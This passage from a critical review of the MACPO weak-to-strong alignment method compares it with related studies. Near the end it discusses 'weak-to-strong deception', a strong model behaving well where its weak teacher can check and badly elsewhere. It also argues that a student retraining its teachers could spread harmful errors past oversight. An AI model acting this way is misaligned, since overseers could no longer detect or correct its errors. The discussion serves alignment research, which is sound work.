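Self-rewarding does train on its own good answers, but "collapse" is too strong a word for its results. Its average rose from 54.96 to 56.57, then fell about one point to 55.62, and its score on PKU-SafeRLHF rose in every round. Its average did stop improving early, which is a disadvantage.

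The experiments also don't include a version of MACPO trained without bad answers. Lyu and colleagues infer that penalising bad behaviour works because naive fine-tuning scored poorly, but MACPO also uses more teachers and more rounds than naive fine-tuning. Repeated fine-tuning on only the improving teachers' good answers would have been a better test.

### Whether the student outgrew its teachers

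After naive fine-tuning, but before MACPO's rounds, the student scored lower on helpfulness than its teachers. Its answers to a sample of 100 questions had an average reward of 37.96, while the teachers' averages ranged from 42.31 to 42.94. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the starting student is poorly aligned with its teachers, and say this is why they train it first in every round. With MACPO, the student's average on the full test set reached 58.06 after one round and 69.81 after three, far above the teachers' starting averages.

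All three teachers also improved in every round, and their scores eventually passed those of the best 70-billion-parameter baselines. Lyu and colleagues rightly count this as a success for mutual learning. But their plot of the teachers' progress leaves out the student, and they don't say whether the final student beats the final teachers. The plot's axes extend to 70 on both HH-RLHF subsets and to 64 on PKU-SafeRLHF, close to the student's final scores, so the best teachers may have ended up about level with the student.

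If models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can reach such scores, the test probably depends more on the style of an answer than on any ability that requires a 70-billion-parameter model. MACPO could still be a good way to teach that style, but the experiment would then provide little evidence about whether weaker models can supervise a stronger one on tasks they can't do themselves.

It is unclear whether the "strong" student, Llama 2 70B, is stronger than all its teachers. One teacher, Llama 3 8B, belongs to a newer generation, and newer small models often match older large ones. The usual way to check is to train every model on gold labels and compare the scores. Lyu and colleagues did this for the teachers but not for the student, so they lack the strong ceiling needed to compute the performance gap recovered (PGR).

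MACPO's student might outscore the same model fine-tuned on gold good answers, which is the obvious ceiling to use. The teachers had that training and scored only about 42 to 43 on helpfulness. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* reports a similar 41.36 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on the good answers in HH-RLHF, although it may have used a different reward model. MACPO's student scored well above these figures, so its PGR could exceed 1. Training the student on the gold preference pairs through DPO would provide a more demanding comparison.

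MACPO can plausibly produce better answers than the gold ones because every round pushes the models away from the answers that people rejected. Each gold pair contrasts a worse answer with a better one, and repeated training can move a model further in the direction of that difference than the preferred answers go. This is useful when the direction is right, but it also amplifies side effects such as long-windedness.

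### Unequal resources

MACPO also gets more information than the baselines. Its negative teachers learn from 5,000 gold bad answers, which none of the other methods uses. It has three teachers, including the newer Llama 3, while RLAIF uses only Llama 2 7B. Self-rewarding gets no teacher supervision once its rounds begin. MACPO's lead therefore comes partly from this extra information, but the comparisons don't show how much.

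RLAIF is a particularly weak baseline in this form because its grader is a small model trained to answer questions, not to compare answers. The same human-labeled gold pairs that train MACPO's positive and negative teachers could instead train a small reward model to rank the student's answers for DPO. This baseline would be closer to how developers train assistants. If MACPO beat it, the case for the method would be much stronger.

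The comparison is fairer on computation. Lyu and colleagues argue that each round of MACPO takes about as long as a round of RLAIF, RLCD or self-rewarding, or less, because those methods all sample the large model twice. By their timings, three rounds of self-rewarding would need about 12 hours to generate answers. MACPO would need about 9 hours if the negative agents answer each question only once, or 13.5 if they answer again in every round, as in the paper's pseudocode. However, Lyu and colleagues leave out training. MACPO starts by training eight models and then updates four in each round, and the student also computes the perplexity of 15,000 answers per round. The additional models are small, so the total amount of computation is probably still reasonable.

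Lyu and colleagues name two limitations. They produced bad answers only by fine-tuning on bad examples, and suggest that adversarial prompts could produce a wider variety. They also evaluated MACPO only on helpfulness and harmlessness, and leave tasks such as mathematical reasoning and programming to future work. Those tasks would be a better test of weak supervision, because an answer can be checked for correctness however well it is written. MT-Bench includes some mathematics and coding questions, but the paper gives only the overall score.

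## What other weak-to-strong studies add

No rerun of MACPO by another team has turned up. Later papers cite it, but even *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), which has a similar aim and tests five weak-to-strong baselines, does not compare against it. Other studies therefore provide evidence only about MACPO's ideas, usually one at a time and with other models.

### Contrast without mutual teaching

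MACPO's student learns to prefer a weak teacher's answer to one from a deliberately bad model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that pairs like this can improve a strong model even when both answers are worse than its own. The student learns how to improve from the difference in quality between the two answers, the "delta", so it can surpass the better one.

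Their pilot experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked model answers, excluding answers from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the better answers cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

The main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B, an openly developed assistant, before its preference training. Training it to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu's original preference data, which includes answers from 70-billion-parameter models and uses GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which matched GPT-4o's judgment about 80% of the time. MACPO also labels answers by which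 model wrote them, so this result supports that part of its design.

Qwen 2.5 3B is not clearly weaker than the student, since it averages 57.5 and scores twice as high as the student on a hard mathematics test. A clearer case comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, on which Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 and the student 76.0. Training the student to prefer Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's raised its score to 81.5.

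Delta learning could explain much of MACPO's gain without mutual teaching. The positive teachers learned from gold good answers and the negative student learned, indirectly, from gold bad ones, so the answers in each pair differ widely in quality from the start. Delta learning could also explain why freezing the teachers lowered the student's scores. Geng and colleagues found smaller gains when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the student, but little extra benefit from improving those answers once they were about as good as the student's own. MACPO's student overtakes its teachers' starting scores in the first round, so frozen teachers would fall further behind while retrained ones keep up. If so, the teachers need to be good enough, but they don't have to learn from the student in particular.

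In a small experiment on style, a student went far past its examples. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 6 bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, and it then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone reduced the number to 4.4. This makes it more credible that MACPO's student could become long-winded.

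Another experiment reversed MACPO's rule that good answers should be unfamiliar and bad ones familiar. Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, and its average score still rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. The experiment had only one round of training, so it doesn't rule out trouble in later rounds.

### When the contrast should help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple yes/no classifier. In their setting, each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of this angle, so that 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means chance. Let $e$ be the part of the model's direction (scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to the correct one, which represents its errors. The subscripts 0, $c$ and $r$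 stand for the student, the teacher whose labels it learns to prefer, and the worse teacher whose labels it learns to reject. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of such teachers satisfy the condition, because random errors hardly overlap.

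The formula suggests a better argument for MACPO's pairing rule than the one from model collapse. If the preferred teacher shares the student's errors, the right side grows and training is more likely to do harm. If the rejected teacher shares them, the right side shrinks, because moving away from that teacher also moves the student away from its own mistakes. So the good answers should come from a model whose errors differ from the student's, and the bad answers from one whose errors are similar. MACPO does roughly this, and the argument would explain why the student did much worse when its bad answers came from the negative teachers.

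The proof covers a very simple model and a simpler loss than DPO. Language models trained on much of the same internet text also don't make random errors. Still, the proof gives a plausible reason why hard negatives might matter and identifies what could go wrong if teachers and student become too alike.

### Simpler ways to use a weak model

A weak model can judge answers instead of writing them. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, fine-tune a small model on some human preferences, have it choose the better answer in many unlabelled pairs, and train the strong student on those choices with DPO. Even a model with 125 million parameters can judge the pairs, and the resulting students sometimes match or beat students trained on human labels.

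Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, improve on this by giving more weight to pairs on which the annotator is confident. Their annotator is a small reward model. If it gives the two answers scores $s^+$ and $s^-$, with $s^+$ the higher, the pair's weight in the loss is

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 1$$

A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.91. The experiments used annotators with at most 0.5 billion parameters and students with up to 7 billion. With human labels for 20% of the pairs, the method beat standard DPO with human labels for all of them.

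That is an impressive saving, but the results measure how often a separate reward model prefers the student's answer after preference training to its answer before. They don't show how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student closed, and each comes from a single run. On HH-RLHF, part of the explanation may be that human labels are noisy and a confident annotator mostly keeps the clear cases. The method also resembles a comparison missing from the MACPO paper, which would train a small reward model on the gold pairs.

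Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), which Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, transfers the change that alignment made to a small model. It compares the small model's probabilities before and after alignment and trains the strong student to change in the same direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wspo}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

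Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the student amplifies the change. It was 0.1 in the experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so if alignment raised an answer's log-probability by 0.5 in the weak model, the student was trained to raise it by 5. With Qwen2 1.5B as the weak model, Zhu and colleagues raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. WSPO doesn't need pairs of answers at this stage and can train even on rejected answers.

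*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* proposes ConG, which also compares a weak model before and after alignment but uses the difference to write better answers. At each step, its contrastive decoding favours words that alignment made more likely. Suppose the aligned model gives one word a probability of 0.4, the same as before alignment, and another 0.3, up from 0.1. Contrastive decoding can favour the second word, even though ordinary decoding would favour the first. The student first imitates the resulting answers, then learns through DPO to prefer them to its own.

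With Qwen2.5 3B as the weak model and the 7B version as the student, ConG raised the student's average on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 35.2 to 52.7, while Tao and Li's method reached 43.5. The last 4.7 points of ConG's gain came from its DPO stage, which trains the student to prefer a teacher's answer to its own. SPIN used the same kind of pair in the MACPO experiments, but its scores fell. The obvious difference is the quality of the teachers' answers, which fits the suspicion that SPIN was training the student to prefer worse answers.

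ConG raised Qwen's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 21.7 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 10.7. MACPO's lead has not been corrected for length, and an unknown part of it could disappear if it were.

WSPO averaged 25.6 in these experiments, almost ten points below the untrained student. Zhu and colleagues had found that it gave a ten-point gain on Arena-Hard with similar models. The settings differ, but a method can look much worse as a baseline in someone else's paper than in its own. The same caution applies to the six baselines in the MACPO paper.

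| Method | What it needs from the weak side | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | Gold good and bad answers; several teachers, each with a negative copy | Teachers' answers over its negative copy's, for three rounds |
| Delta learning | Two small models of different quality | The better model's answers over the worse one's |
| Weak annotator, with or without confidence weights | Some gold preference pairs and many unlabelled pairs | The annotator's choices |
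| WSPO | One weak model before and after alignment | The change in the weak model's probabilities |
| ConG | One weak model before and after alignment | Contrastively decoded answers, then those answers over its own |

All the alternatives are simpler than MACPO, and none retrains the weak model on the student's answers. But aligning the weak model still requires a preference signal. Several of these experiments also used students that had already learned from strong supervision (Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), which gave them an easier start than MACPO's student, a base model. It would be reasonable to try these methods first, but the scores don't show that they would beat MACPO from the same starting point.

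Simpler methods also seem to work less well as the gap between the models widens. ConG's gains were larger when the weak and strong models were closer in size. The Brbić Lab, which developed confidence weighting, reports that the method helps less as the strong model grows. This limitation is minor for ordinary training but more serious for overseeing superhuman models, where the gap would be very large.

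### Whether the gains hold up elsewhere

Lyu and colleagues mostly tested MACPO on questions from the same dataset as its training questions. Le, Cao and colleagues examined what happens when the test data come from a different dataset in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). They studied reward models instead of chat assistants, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The weak teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

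A student that did well on the dataset it was trained on often gained much less on others. With Qwen models and plain training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points there but by only 0.52 on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. When trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with OpenAI's confidence loss, the student reached a PGR of 1,537.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF but scored 0.39 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data. That PGR is so high mainly because the gap between the weak teacher and the strong ceiling was tiny.

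Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations towards features of one dataset, so they add a penalty for moving those representations away from the pretrained model's. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but some students still did worse than their teachers on new data. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness questions.

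This makes MACPO's negligible lead over RLCD on MT-Bench more worrying, but it is not direct evidence against MACPO, because reward models and chat models may behave differently.

Gains can also disappear at larger scale. Wen and colleagues' Claude agents developed methods on small Qwen models, and one of the leading methods improved a production model by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. MACPO's 70-billion-parameter student is much larger than those Qwen models, but it is from the 2023 generation, and nobody seems to have tried MACPO on a current frontier model.

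### Errors the weak teacher can't see

An average score can miss the failures that matter most for oversight, because a student could behave well where its teacher can check and badly elsewhere. Yang and colleagues (2025) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They studied it in models trained with DPO and a related method. To reduce it, they proposed training through models of intermediate size.

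In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for "blind-spot deception" in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the same datasets as MACPO. They trained Llama models in four ways, with different combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the weak and strong models. For each pair of answers, they used a model's average log-probability per token to compute its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the human-preferred answer was better. They counted a strong model's error as blind-spot deception if the strong model's confidence was below 0.25 and the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75.

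Across the eight combinations of method and dataset, between 0.2% and 45.7% of strong-model errors met this definition. The highest share came from PKU-SafeRLHF with reinforcement learning for both models. The next highest was 16.2%, and the other six were below 8%. So the problem can be large, but its size depends heavily on the training method and the data.

"Deception" is a misleading name for this measure, because it counts confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure, and these need not involve intent to mislead. Osooli and colleagues also found that the share of such mistakes was higher when the strong model's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They suggest using this variation as an early warning. But part of the correlation probably follows from how the measure is defined, since a model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't make confident mistakes. The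 study also doesn't include a strong model trained on gold labels for comparison, so it's unclear how many of these mistakes come from weak supervision.

Even so, this kind of check would be useful for MACPO. The paper reports whether answers improved on average, but not whether the remaining errors were concentrated where the teachers were least reliable.

### When the student retrains its teachers

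MACPO's mutual learning creates a further problem for the analogy with human oversight, though this is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental finding. The weak teachers stand in for people and are meant to supply a standard that the student doesn't set. But after the starting models are ready, Lyu and colleagues give the teachers and student only questions, with no new gold labels, and train the teachers on the student's answers in each round. Human supervisors in the same position would learn what a good answer looks like from the system they are supposed to supervise.

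Suppose the student confidently recommends a harmful medical treatment that sounds sensible, where the teachers would originally have given different advice. MACPO trains all three teachers on the student's answer without filtering it, so in the next round they may recommend the treatment too. The perplexity filter is likely to select their advice because it now has low perplexity for the student, and DPO then makes the student more likely to repeat it. Agreement among the teachers would be little reassurance, because they all learned the advice from the student. The frozen negative agents might not help either, since they reproduce the kinds of bad behaviour in the original data and may never make this new mistake.

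The logistic-regression result suggests the same danger. As the teachers come to share the student's errors, the contrast between good and bad answers becomes more likely to reinforce those errors than to correct them.

The best argument for retraining the teachers is that better teachers supply better examples. Freezing them lowered the student's scores, so retraining did more good than harm on the available tests. Human judges, who took no part in training, also strongly preferred the final student's answers to the baselines'. If errors shared by the teachers and student had become a serious problem, these results should have shown some sign of it. People also learn from capable assistants and colleagues without losing the ability to criticise them.

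This is a good reply for questions that people can judge, where outside evaluation can catch bad drift. It is much weaker for the problem that motivates the research, where evaluators might miss the same errors as the teachers. A higher reward-model score in the frozen-teacher test doesn't rule out mistakes that the reward model also fails to recognise.

Researchers could test the argument fairly easily by planting a specific false belief in the student before the first round and using questions with known answers to measure whether it spreads to the teachers. They could also keep a frozen copy of each original positive teacher outside the training loop and examine the questions on which the retrained teacher has moved towards the student. The old teacher would often be wrong, but its disagreements with the retrained one would help people choose which answers to check.
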